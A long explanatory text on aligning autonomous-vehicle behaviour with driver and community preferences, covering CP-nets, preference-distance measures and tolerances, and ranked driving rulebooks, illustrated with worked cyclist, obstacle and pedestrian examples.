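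Even then, it would show only which exceptions people accept. An earlier version of the paper, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), describes the work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right rather than what is right. A SEP-net of public opinion could help legislators decide which exceptions to write into traffic law, but it doesn't give a manufacturer permission to program those exceptions before the law includes them.

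### What the nets leave out

CP-nets don't represent magnitudes, so "hold back" covers both a three-second wait and a three-minute one, though few drivers would feel the same about both. A formula with numerical weights can express how much delay a wider gap is worth, but somebody has to supply the weights.

The features also take only a few fixed values. If "wide" means at least 1.5 metres, a gap of 1.49 metres counts as narrow, and under the community's net the car holds back because of one centimetre. An engineer can soften this by adding values, such as one, one and a half and two metres, but the tables grow quickly. If timing depends on four possible gaps and four possible speeds, residents have to fill in a table of 16 rows.

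Boutilier and colleagues also limit their account to single decisions with complete information and no risk. Overtaking a cyclist falls outside those limits, because the cyclist might swerve around a pothole after the car has committed to passing.

A net can also imply more than people meant. The arrow from gap to timing shows that the preferred timing depends on the gap, but it also makes the gap the more important feature. The community's net therefore implies that a wide gap later is better than a narrow gap now, even if nobody asked the residents to compare the two. Before using the net, engineers could show residents a simulation of both options and check that they agree with this ranking.

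A driver who answers "I don't mind" to one question can make their answers contradictory. Suppose a driver doesn't mind whether the gap is wide or narrow, but wants the car to pass now if it is wide and hold back if it is narrow. Then passing in a wide gap is better than holding back from one, which is as good as holding back from a narrow gap. Holding back from a narrow gap is better than passing in one, which is as good as passing in a wide gap. That makes passing in a wide gap better than itself, so no ranking fits the driver's answers. Software that collects preferences has to detect such contradictions and ask again.

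The modeller chooses the features before residents vote, and residents can't vote on a feature that isn't in the net. If the modeller leaves out whether the cyclist is a child, the car will treat child and adult cyclists alike, however strongly residents feel about it. The thirteen kinds of reason from the Delft interviews would be a sensible checklist, and a city could publish its draft list of features so that people can object to what is missing before they fill in any tables.

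## Measuring disagreement and setting a tolerance

In the cyclist case, the community wants cars to pass slowly and the driver wants to pass briskly. If the car always followed the community's net, there would be little point in asking drivers what they want. The 2018 procedure by Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable follows people's preferences when they are close enough to ethical principles. *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, a book chapter, applies the same idea to the ethical principles of a person's community. For a car, the software would calculate the preference distance, a number from 0 to 1, between the driver's net and the community's, and compare it with a tolerance.

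### The two thresholds

Rossi and Mattei describe a procedure with two thresholds. If the distance between the nets is within the first, the tolerance, the car takes the driver's favourite outcome. If not, the software goes down the driver's ranking until it reaches a "satisfactory compromise", as defined by the second threshold. CartaBinaria's *Value Alignment*, a set of student notes on a lecture Loreggia gave in 2021, specifies that the compromise must be less than the second threshold away from the best decision under the ethical principles. For the car, that decision would be the community's favourite outcome.

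The second threshold requires a measure of how far apart two outcomes are, and a simple one is the number of features on which they differ. For example, a threshold of one would allow the car to take any outcome that differs from the community's favourite in at most one feature.

On an open road, the driver's favourite differs from the community's only in speed, so the car would pass briskly even if the driver had failed the first test. With so few features, no option falls between the two favourites, so a stricter second threshold would leave only the community's.

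On a road too narrow for a wide gap, the driver's first choice differs from the community's in both timing and speed, so the software rejects it and moves down the driver's ranking. It then finds two candidates, passing slowly now or waiting and then passing briskly. Each differs from the community's choice in one feature, and neither net ranks one above the other. Whether the car squeezes past the cyclist or waits then depends on the programmer's tie-break.

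Loreggia's experiments showed no significant loss for the person. But if the car did exactly what the community wants, this driver would give up one feature on the open road and two on the narrow one.

According to a summary of Loreggia's work, ethical principles override a person's preferences whenever the two conflict. The procedure is less strict, since a driver who disagrees with the community can still prevail if the disagreement is small enough. This leniency seems reasonable for a custom about who pulls in on a narrow street, but less so for a guideline that protects someone from injury.

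### Counting the disagreements

The distance is based on a measure that the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938. For two complete rankings of the same items, the Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, so Loreggia and colleagues adapted a version for partial rankings. Each pair of outcomes adds:

- 0 if both nets rank it the same way, or neither net ranks it
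- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways
- a penalty *p* if only one net ranks it

They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The penalty *p* has to be at least 0.5. Suppose one net ranks x above y, another ranks y above x, and a third doesn't rank them. The first two nets are 1 apart on this pair, and each is *p* away from the third. If *p* were 0.4, the distance from the first net to the second through the third would be 0.8, which is less than the direct distance of 1, and a valid distance measure doesn't allow that. Loreggia and colleagues also keep *p* below 1, so that leaving a pair unranked counts as a smaller disagreement than ranking it the other way.

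The cyclist case has eight outcomes and therefore 28 pairs. With a penalty of 0.5, they add up as follows:

| How the nets treat the pair | Number of pairs | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rank it the same way | 8 | 0 |
| They rank it in opposite ways | 7 | 7 |
| Only the community's net ranks it | 7 | 3.5 |
| Only the driver's net ranks it | 4 | 2 |
| Neither ranks it | 2 | 0, and left out of the division |

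The distance is 12.5/26, or about 0.48. Four of the seven opposite rankings are between passes that differ only in speed. The other three are about whether to hold back when the gap is narrow.

Nearly half of the total comes from pairs that only one net ranks, so the distance depends heavily on the penalty *p*. As *p* approaches 1, the distance rises towards 18/26, or 0.69. A tolerance of 0.5 would accept this driver at a penalty of 0.5 but not at 0.6. The calculation treats an unranked pair the same way whether the driver doesn't care, never thought about it, or can't express the preference in the CP-net format.

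### Estimating the distance from the tables

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. Nine features with two values each produce 512 outcomes and more than 130,000 pairs, and the software may need a long chain of flips to compare a single pair. Loreggia and colleagues showed that no method can always check in polynomial time even whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. (Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the nets.)

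They therefore proposed an estimate called O-CPD, short for O-legal CP-net distance. It puts the features in a fixed order, then turns each net into a complete ranking by comparing outcomes on the first feature, breaking ties with the second, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words. O-CPD is the share of all pairs of outcomes that the two rankings put in opposite orders. As in feature-by-feature voting, the order of the features has to suit both nets.

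The software can calculate O-CPD from the preference tables without writing out either ranking. It first gives each feature the same parents in both nets. In the cyclist case, the driver's single row for timing, "now over hold back", becomes two rows with that same preference, one for a wide gap and one for a narrow gap. The software then compares the nets and finds two rows that differ, the row for speed and the row for timing when the gap is narrow.

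With *m* features in total, a differing row contributes

2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *q*)

where *f* is the number of features that come later in the order and *q* is the number of parents. The software adds up these contributions and divides by the total number of pairs, 2^(*m* − 1) × (2^*m* − 1), which is 28 here.

The gap has to come before timing, but speed can go anywhere, so there are three possible orders:

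| Order of features | Speed row | Timing row | O-CPD | With a tolerance of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed, gap, timing | 16 | 2 | 18/28 = 0.64 | Reject |
| Gap, speed, timing | 8 | 2 | 10/28 = 0.36 | Accept |
| Gap, timing, speed | 4 | 4 | 8/28 = 0.29 | Accept |

The same driver with the same wishes passes or fails depending on where an engineer puts speed in the list of features. Loreggia and colleagues note that the order can change the result. The order amounts to a judgement about which features matter most, but nobody asked the community or the driver to make it.

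A disagreement about the first feature always gives a distance of more than 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 or less gives the community a veto over that feature. A city might rank the gap first for this reason, but that wouldn't restrain this driver, who also prefers a wide gap. The driver's wish to squeeze past appears in the timing table, where it contributes at most 4 of the 28.

A second estimate, I-CPD, needs no shared order. Each differing row contributes 2^(*m* − 1 − *q* + *s*), where *s* is the number of features that depend directly on the row's feature. In the cyclist case, speed contributes 4 and timing contributes 2, for a total of 6. The published formula for the maximum counts each feature once, giving a maximum of 14 and a distance of 0.43. But two completely opposite nets would then score 16/14, more than the intended maximum of 1. Counting every row gives a maximum of 16 and a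 distance of 0.375. With a tolerance of 0.4, the choice between these maximums could decide whether the car follows the driver.

With only three features, engineers can avoid these problems by calculating the exact distance, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. They still have to choose the penalty.

### Tests on random nets

Loreggia and colleagues tested both estimates on nets with two to nine features, using 1,000 randomly generated nets of each size. For a pair of nets with nine features, computing the exact distance took 32,929 milliseconds on average, while each estimate took 27 milliseconds.

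The difference matters less for a car than it would seem, because the software needs to recalculate the distance only when the driver's or the community's net changes, not for each cyclist. Most drivers could wait 33 seconds for that. Larger nets are a bigger problem, because each extra feature roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the pairs, 15 features would take about a day and a half.

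To test accuracy, the researchers took three nets at a time and checked which of two was closer to the third. O-CPD gave a different answer from the exact distance about 9% of the time, and I-CPD about 13%. Both were more accurate than two simple measures that only compared the tables row by row.

The researchers also report that the estimates were off by no more than 10% on average, but their formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the cyclist case, O-CPD is about a third too high with speed first and two fifths too low with speed last, yet the average over the three orders is only 11% too low. Someone setting a tolerance needs to know how far off the estimate can be for one driver, which this kind of average doesn't show.

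Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained a neural network to estimate the distance instead. A pair of encoders compresses each net's arrows and tables into a short list of numbers, and further layers turn the two lists into a distance. They trained the network on pairs of random nets with their exact distances. There are 481,776 possible nets with four two-valued features and more than 5 × 10^40 with seven, so the training examples could cover only a tiny fraction of the larger nets.

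On nets with four to seven features, the network's estimates were off by about 0.025 on average, compared with 0.037 to 0.053 for I-CPD. It was also faster, taking 0.14 milliseconds per comparison with seven features, against 4.65 for I-CPD. But Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues found in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* that the network was worse at judging which of two nets is closer to a third. With seven features, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for I-CPD. The error in the distance is more relevant to a tolerance, because the software compares one distance with a fixed number. An average error of 0.025 would be good enough for most drivers, though it could put someone near the tolerance on the wrong side.

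The researchers lacked real data, so they generated all of these nets at random. A random net is as likely to rank a narrow gap above a wide one as below it. Real drivers and communities probably agree on most features, so the distances between their nets should mostly be small. Distances between random pairs cluster around the middle of the scale, so the neural network had few examples of nets that nearly match.

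The error rates for O-CPD may not carry over either. Its errors come entirely from pairs that at least one net leaves unranked. Loreggia and colleagues proved that, among nets that share an order of features, those without arrows leave the most pairs unranked. A driver whose wishes are all unconditional has a net without arrows, and there may be many such drivers. Before relying on the estimates, a manufacturer should collect nets from a few hundred people and compare the estimates with the exact distances.

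### What a tolerance lets through

With a tolerance of 0, the car follows the driver only if the two nets rank everything identically, and with a tolerance of 1, it always follows the driver. The values in between have no obvious meaning in traffic.

Suppose engineers use O-CPD with the gap first and speed second, and set the tolerance at 0.4. The driver's distance is 0.36, so the car follows the driver. On the narrow road, it passes the cyclist immediately, briskly and with a narrow gap, which the community ranks last of all eight outcomes. A small distance between two nets means they agree about most pairs of outcomes, but it doesn't limit how bad the driver's choice can be on a particular road.

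The tolerance can also exclude people whose views went into the guideline. In the cyclist case, Ann, Ben and Carla produced the community's net by majority vote. By the exact measure with a penalty of 0.5, Ann is 0.36 from it, Ben 0.20 and Carla 0.52. Carla is further from the guideline than the impatient driver, and with a tolerance of 0.4 her own car would overrule her. That may be fair, since she lost the vote on the gap. But a city should calculate these distances before it sets a tolerance, because one that seems generous may exclude a large share of its residents.

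Adding features that everyone agrees on makes the distance smaller. Suppose the engineers add whether the car signals before passing and whether it uses its headlights at night, and both sides want it to do both. The exact distance between the community and the impatient driver drops from 0.48 to 0.36, although they still disagree just as much about cyclists. A manufacturer that wanted to satisfy its customers could bring almost any of them within the tolerance by adding such features, perhaps without meaning to.

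Drivers could also game the test by misstating their preferences. If the impatient driver claimed to prefer passing slowly, the distance would fall to 0.20. The car would then pass slowly but still squeeze past the cyclist on the narrow road, so drivers who care more about avoiding a wait than about speed would have a good reason to lie.

The right tolerance probably also depends on the place. A city might accept more departure from its guideline on an empty main road than outside a school at the end of the school day. Loreggia and colleagues point out that a CP-net models one domain and doesn't specify when to switch to another. Someone would have to define where and when a different net or tolerance applies.

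Whoever sets the tolerance would do better to start from what the car would do than from a number, because people can judge whether a car should squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow road much more easily than whether a tolerance of 0.4 is too high. Engineers could simulate a range of drivers on typical roads and list what the car would do for each at tolerances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

### Disagreements that could hurt someone

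Like the methods for combining residents' nets, the distance doesn't account for how much harm a disagreement could do. Ann differs from the community only in wanting cars to pass briskly, and her distance is 0.36. The driver who claims to prefer slow passes but still wants to squeeze past cyclists has a distance of 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.3, the car would overrule Ann and follow that driver.

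AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives an example with higher stakes. A dog runs into the road while another car is approaching. The driver can hit the dog, swerve into the other lane and risk a head-on crash, or leave the road and perhaps hit some trees. If two people disagree about whether hitting the dog is worse than risking the crash, their disagreement adds 1 to the total before the division. If they also disagree about whether hitting the dog is worse than risking hitting the trees, that adds another 1.

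*Ethics2vec* argues that human and machine values can be aligned only in a common space where one can measure distances, even though many values are hard to compare, such as a patient's life and the cost of a treatment. Kendall's measure has the advantage of providing a distance by counting pairs, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given risk of injury. But because it leaves out that judgment, it can't distinguish a dangerous disagreement from a trivial one.

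The simplest way to reduce the disagreement is to rule out some outcomes before comparing the nets. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) studies how to combine CP-nets with hard constraints, which an outcome must satisfy, and soft constraints, which it can violate to some degree. A city could add a hard constraint requiring the car to hold back whenever the gap would be narrow. This removes two of the eight outcomes. The exact distance between the community and the impatient driver then falls to 6/15, or 0.40, and they disagree only about speed.

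The car could still wait behind the cyclist and then pass briskly with a narrow gap. The city could rule this out too, by requiring slow speed whenever the gap is narrow. The distance is then 4/10, which is again 0.40. The second limit makes the road safer for cyclists without changing the distance, so the distance is a poor guide to whether the limits are strict enough.

Fixed limits need definitions and exceptions. If "narrow" means less than 1.5 metres, the car may have to follow a cyclist for the whole length of a country lane. Still, limits protect the cyclist whatever the tolerance is. The tolerance then only decides matters such as how fast the car passes when it has plenty of room, which seems a much better use for it.

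Engineers could also give more weight to disagreements that could lead to an injury. If squeezing past a cyclist counted ten times as much as a brisk pass with a wide gap, the driver who wants to squeeze past would no longer look closer to the community than Ann. But someone would have to justify that factor of ten, and the method would lose its main advantage of working without such numbers.

Another approach doesn't use a distance measure. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues examine how to make a group's conflicting preferences consistent by discarding some of them. The driver's and the community's statements conflict on speed, and on timing when the gap is narrow. A city could keep the driver's statement on speed and the community's on timing. The car would then pass briskly on an open road and hold back on a narrow one.

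This lets both sides easily see who prevailed on each feature, and it stops drivers from gaining permission to squeeze past by conceding on speed. It takes more work, because someone has to decide which statement to discard in each conflict. That is manageable for three features. With dozens, a city could do this only for features that affect other people's safety and use a tolerance for the rest.

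## Ranking the rules and planning by the ranking

Fixed limits protect a cyclist better than a tolerance does, but they don't help a planner choose a trajectory when every option breaks one. A rulebook helps by ranking the driving rules, with avoiding injury near the top and comfort near the bottom. When the car can't keep every rule, it breaks lower ones to keep higher ones.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, introduced the format, which they used for the self-driving cars of their employer, nuTonomy. A rule in a rulebook is a formula that gives each trajectory a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. (Strictly speaking, the formula scores the movements of everyone on the road, since a collision depends on the other car too.)

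The choice of formula matters most when the car has to break the rule. A formula that gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise treats a brief excess like a long one. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h, and one car speeds for ten seconds and peaks at 47 km/h, while another speeds for four seconds and peaks at 65 km/h. The second car's violation is smaller if only time counts (4 against 10), but larger if time is multiplied by the largest excess (80 against 20). Whoever writes the formula is therefore judging what makes speeding bad.

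The rulebook then ranks the rules, but it doesn't have to rank every pair. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The resulting order of trajectories can be partial, as with a CP-net, but a rulebook also records how badly a trajectory breaks each rule, which a CP-net does not, so it can distinguish a three-second wait from a three-minute one.

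### Getting past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the format with a car that approaches an obstacle in its lane. The car has four possible trajectories, and four rules apply. It breaks the blockage rule if the obstacle stops it, the lane-keeping rule if it crosses the lane boundary, and the clearance rule if it comes closer to the obstacle than a set minimum. The path-length rule measures how far the car drives.

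| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: gets stuck behind the obstacle | Broken | Kept | Broken | Shortest |
| b: passes inside the lane | Kept | Kept | Broken | Second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary to pass | Kept | Broken | Kept | Third shortest |
| d: does the same by a longer path | Kept | Broken | Kept | Longest |

The rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither ranks above the other.

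Trajectory a comes last because the other three all do better on the top rule, which outweighs anything they do worse. Trajectory c ranks above d because it does better on length, their only difference. Trajectory b does better than c and d on lane keeping but worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates b from them, so the rulebook does not rank b against either. This leaves b and c as the two candidates that no other trajectory beats.

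The remaining decision is whether lane keeping ranks above clearance. If it does, the order is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a. When Censi and colleagues ran both versions on nuTonomy's research platform with a stationary vehicle in the way, the planner produced a close pass inside the lane in the first case and a path across the lane boundary in the second.

This ranking works better for passing a parked van than for passing a cyclist. Because avoiding blockage ranks first and lane keeping second, the car would squeeze past a cyclist rather than wait behind. A city that wanted cars to wait would have to rank clearance above avoiding blockage.

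### Refining a rulebook without overturning it

A partial ranking lets several parties work on the same rulebook. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in it:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no ranking between them, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into a single rule, for example by adding up their violations with positive weights.
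- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

In the obstacle example, a national body could rank blockage above lane keeping and clearance without ranking those two against each other. That puts trajectory a last, ties c with d, and leaves b unranked against both. A region could then rank clearance above lane keeping, which puts c and d ahead of b. The maker could add one rule at the bottom that combines path length with the sharpness of the steering, and let the driver set the weight between the two. A driver in a hurry would get c, and one with a carsick passenger might get d if its longer path is gentler. But no setting would let the driver squeeze past on trajectory b, a guarantee that a tolerance does not give.

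Censi and colleagues tested a car that had to change lanes near an intersection. It had one rule against changing lanes too close to the intersection and another, equally ranked, against turning sharply. Changing the weight between the two rules changed the path the planner chose.

The parties have to add their rules in order, though, because only a rule added at the bottom is sure to leave earlier preferences intact. A region that wants a rule about school entrances to outrank comfort has to add it before makers add comfort. If the region thinks of the rule later, it has to insert it in the middle, where it can overturn preferences that makers relied on. Makers would then have to recheck their part of the rulebook, much as they would after a change in the law.

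Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation, developed after an informed public discussion, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Manufacturers could rank the rest differently. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals.

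One of their experiments supports leaving liability to regulators, because it shows that a maker that ranks its own liability first can make a crash more severe. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was driving at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed.

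Data can also supply parts of a rulebook. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from local traffic, and argue that this can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules rank highest. That holds for the rule against collisions, but a car that learned from drivers who pass too closely could do the same without breaking any higher-ranked rule until something went wrong. A public body that sets the highest-ranked rules should probably also set a lower limit on the learned clearance.

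### Learning priorities from the Reasonable Crowd

People's comparisons of trajectories can help set the priorities that a rulebook leaves open. In the obstacle example, someone who prefers c to b ranks clearance above lane keeping for that scene. A preference for c over d does not show which of those rules the person ranks higher, because c and d differ only in length. The most informative pairs to show people are therefore the ones that the partial ranking leaves unranked.

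The Reasonable Crowd study collected comparisons of this kind for 92 driving scenarios, each with several feasible trajectories that people compared in pairs. The typical participant agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a benchmark for planners and a rulebook that matched the group's preference in roughly 80% of pairs, more than the original study's rulebook did.

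The paper attributes much of the remaining 20% to disagreement among people, but disagreement can explain only some of it. The rulebook had to predict the group's preference, which can be clear even when many members dissent. Close votes are harder to predict, but a better rulebook could still match more of them.

Adjusting the priorities separately for each scenario raised the accuracy further, which the paper presents as evidence that people's priorities depend on the situation. Some improvement was likely anyway, because 92 separate rankings can fit the data more closely than one. Still, the conclusion is plausible, and it points to a weakness of using a single ranking. A CP-net can include conditions, such as timing mattering differently when the gap is narrow. Engineers using a rulebook have to write such conditions into the rules or switch to another rulebook, for example outside a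 school.

### Planning level by level

A planner has to pick one trajectory, so engineers usually extend the partial ranking of rules to a complete one first. They can always do this without contradicting the partial ranking, and the best trajectory under the complete ranking is also one that no other trajectory beats under the partial one. The planner then compares trajectories in lexicographic order, starting with the top rule and using a lower rule only when trajectories tie on all higher ones.

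The direct method is to solve one level at a time. The planner first searches for the trajectories that violate the top rule least. Among those, it searches for the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on. With 12 rules this takes 12 searches, each with more restrictions than the last.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) found a way to do it in one. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which also measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. For lane keeping, the usual measure is the car's smallest margin to the lane boundary. If the car crosses the boundary by half a metre at worst, it scores −0.5, whether it returns at once or stays out. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. Duration alone isn't enough either. In one of their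 simulations, a planner that measured only duration drove off the road to let an ambulance pass and never returned to its lane.

Next, they divide each rule's violations into numbered intervals and combine the numbers into one score. Their example has a broken-down vehicle in the lane. Collision can be 0 or 1, lack of progress goes from 0 to 6, and lane violation from 0 to 3. The score is 32 times the first number, plus 4 times the second, plus the third:

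| What the car does | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane violation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes and doesn't return, with a larger lane violation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner chooses the option with the lowest score. Lane violations can't add up to 4, so they can't outweigh one step of a progress violation. Progress and lane violations together can't exceed 27, so they can't outweigh a collision. The score reproduces the ranking exactly, but only because every violation has a fixed number of steps.

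The researchers tested this on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules. Avoiding collisions ranked near the top, followed by making way for ambulances, keeping a safe distance and staying in lane. Speed limits came lower, with comfort and punctuality at the bottom. Because the ambulance rule ranked above lane keeping, the lane rule needed no exception for ambulances. At a busy intersection, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

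Planning with the single score took 0.38 seconds on average. Solving level by level took 4.9 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 68 metres, and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly the same. The failures don't mean that those scenarios had no solution, since the trajectory found at one level always meets the restrictions for the next. They probably happened because the planner searches by random sampling, which can easily miss the few trajectories that the restrictions still allow.

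Even 0.38 seconds is too slow to replan at every 0.2-second step of the simulation, and that was on a powerful workstation. Halder and colleagues intend the planner for situations where the car's normal planner can't satisfy every rule. They also want a safety operator or an automatic check to approve each deliberate violation. If the check fails, the car would carry out a fallback manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

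### Penalties that imitate the levels

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) give up the strict ranking to make planning faster. They sort nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Their planner squares each violation and multiplies it by 100 million, 100,000, 100 or 1, depending on the tier. It then looks for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty, which also includes smaller terms for smooth driving.

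Even with multipliers this far apart, the planner can trade a little safety for comfort, because squaring keeps the penalties for small violations very low. At any one moment, intruding a millimetre on the safety margin at the road's edge adds a penalty of 100, the same as braking 1 m/s² harder than the comfortable maximum. A trade of that size is harmless, but as Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge, a large enough benefit in the lower tiers can outweigh a violation in a higher one. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute, and the planner enforces even collision avoidance through a penalty.

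The researchers tested the planner in 150 simulated scenarios built from Waymo recordings, chosen for their complexity. It planned three seconds ahead and replanned ten times a second, which left 100 milliseconds for each calculation. Without a time limit, half of the calculations took 28 milliseconds or less, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, still slightly too long. About 12% of calculations hit the limit and returned the best trajectory found by then.

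The researchers judged the driving by comparing it with recorded human driving in the same scenarios. The figures below give the share of time steps with no violation in the runs without a time limit. Steps where a rule didn't apply count as compliant, so rules that rarely apply score high.

| Rule | Tier in the planner | Human driver | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions with vehicles | Safety | 98.0% | 98.5% |
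| Stay on the drivable surface | Safety | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Keep off surfaces cars can't cross | Safety | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Obey the speed limit | Regulation | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Keep a safe following distance | Efficiency | 85.9% | 88.5% |

Over 16 rules on safety and regulation, the planner averaged 93.6% compliance and the human drivers 93.7%. The planner broke the top-tier rule of staying on the road more often than people did, but it did better than they did on following distance, which is in the bottom tier. According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, the planner did worse than people mostly in the hardest scenarios, where the car had strayed far from the recorded path. Neither the difference in collision avoidance nor the difference in passing distance to cyclists (98.9% compliance for the planner, 99.3% for people) was statistically significant.

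The tiers did reduce the planner's average deficit on those 16 rules, which grew from 0.04 percentage points to 0.91 when every tier had the same multiplier. Raising all four multipliers to 100 million increased the deficit slightly more, to 1.03, so the improvement came from the order of the tiers and not simply from heavy penalties.

### Ranking when the outcome is uncertain

The rulebooks above compare known outcomes. But a planner has to choose before it knows whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and its choice may affect what the pedestrian does. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the format by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure condenses the possible violations into one number, such as their average or the worst case. Risk up to the threshold counts as zero, and above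 it only the excess counts.

In the paper's example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that someone enters the road whatever the car does. There is another 0.9% chance that someone crosses if the car slows at all, because they think it is yielding, and a further 1% chance that someone crosses only if it brakes hard. The collision rule measures the square of the speed at impact:

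| What the car does | Chance of a collision | Violation if it happens | Average violation | Lower rules broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brakes to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keeps its speed but moves 1 metre out of its lane | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below them, with no ranking between the two. This ranking never changes, yet each of the four trajectories can win:

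| Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Lane-keeping threshold | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0 | 0 | Brakes to a stop |
| Average | 0 | 1 metre | Moves out of its lane |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | Keeps its speed |
| Worst case | 200 | 0 | Slows gently |

The last row is the strangest, because slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping the same speed. But the worst case doesn't depend on how likely a collision is, and a slower impact falls below the threshold. Moving out of the lane looks better here than it might on a real road, because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla collided with an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

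A public body that sets only the order of the rules therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever sets the thresholds. If a regulator wants its ranking to determine how cars behave near pedestrians, it also needs to specify the risk measure and the threshold for the top rules.

Planning with such rules takes more computation, because the planner has to estimate a risk for every candidate. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adapts the level-by-level method to these rules. At each level, the algorithm discards groups of candidates that it can prove are not among the best and passes the rest to the next level. If time runs out, it returns the best candidate found so far, with a guaranteed limit on how far that candidate falls short at each level. The guarantee depends on knowing how sharply the risk can change when the car's plan changes slightly, and it could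 be false if engineers underestimate this.

### When a centimetre outweighs everything below it

A strict ranking can let a trivial gain on a high rule outweigh a large loss on a lower one. Suppose the minimum clearance is 1.5 metres and clearance ranks above lane keeping. One trajectory leaves 1.40 metres and stays in its lane. Another leaves 1.41 metres but crosses half a metre into the next lane. The planner has to choose the second to gain one centimetre, which nobody would notice and the car's sensors might not measure reliably.

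Halder and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they use numbered intervals partly to address it. With intervals of 25 centimetres, shortfalls of 9 and 10 centimetres count the same, so the lane-keeping rule decides. But shortfalls of 24 and 26 centimetres fall into different intervals, so two centimetres would again outweigh any lane violation. Narrower intervals would make this happen more often, while wider ones would hide differences that matter. In their traffic tests, the researchers gave collisions a single interval, so a light scrape and a high-speed crash counted the same under the rule against collisions, and lower-ranked rules would determine how the car crashed if it couldn't avoid hitting something.

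Halder and colleagues also measured the effect of the intervals. In an artificial problem with eight rules and five intervals per rule, the planner broke the second rule more than it had to, and so could keep the third rule, which a strict planner could not. They count this as an error, which shrank as they added intervals, though someone who accepts the objection might call it an improvement.

Thresholds are a more natural reply when a certain level of compliance is enough. If 1.5 metres is enough clearance, the planner has no reason to cross the line for 1.6. Wongpiromsarn introduced thresholds partly to stop the planner from endlessly improving compliance with a high-ranked rule at the expense of lower ones. They don't help in the example above, though, because neither trajectory reaches 1.5 metres, and below that minimum the planner still puts any gain in clearance, however small, ahead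 of the lower rules.

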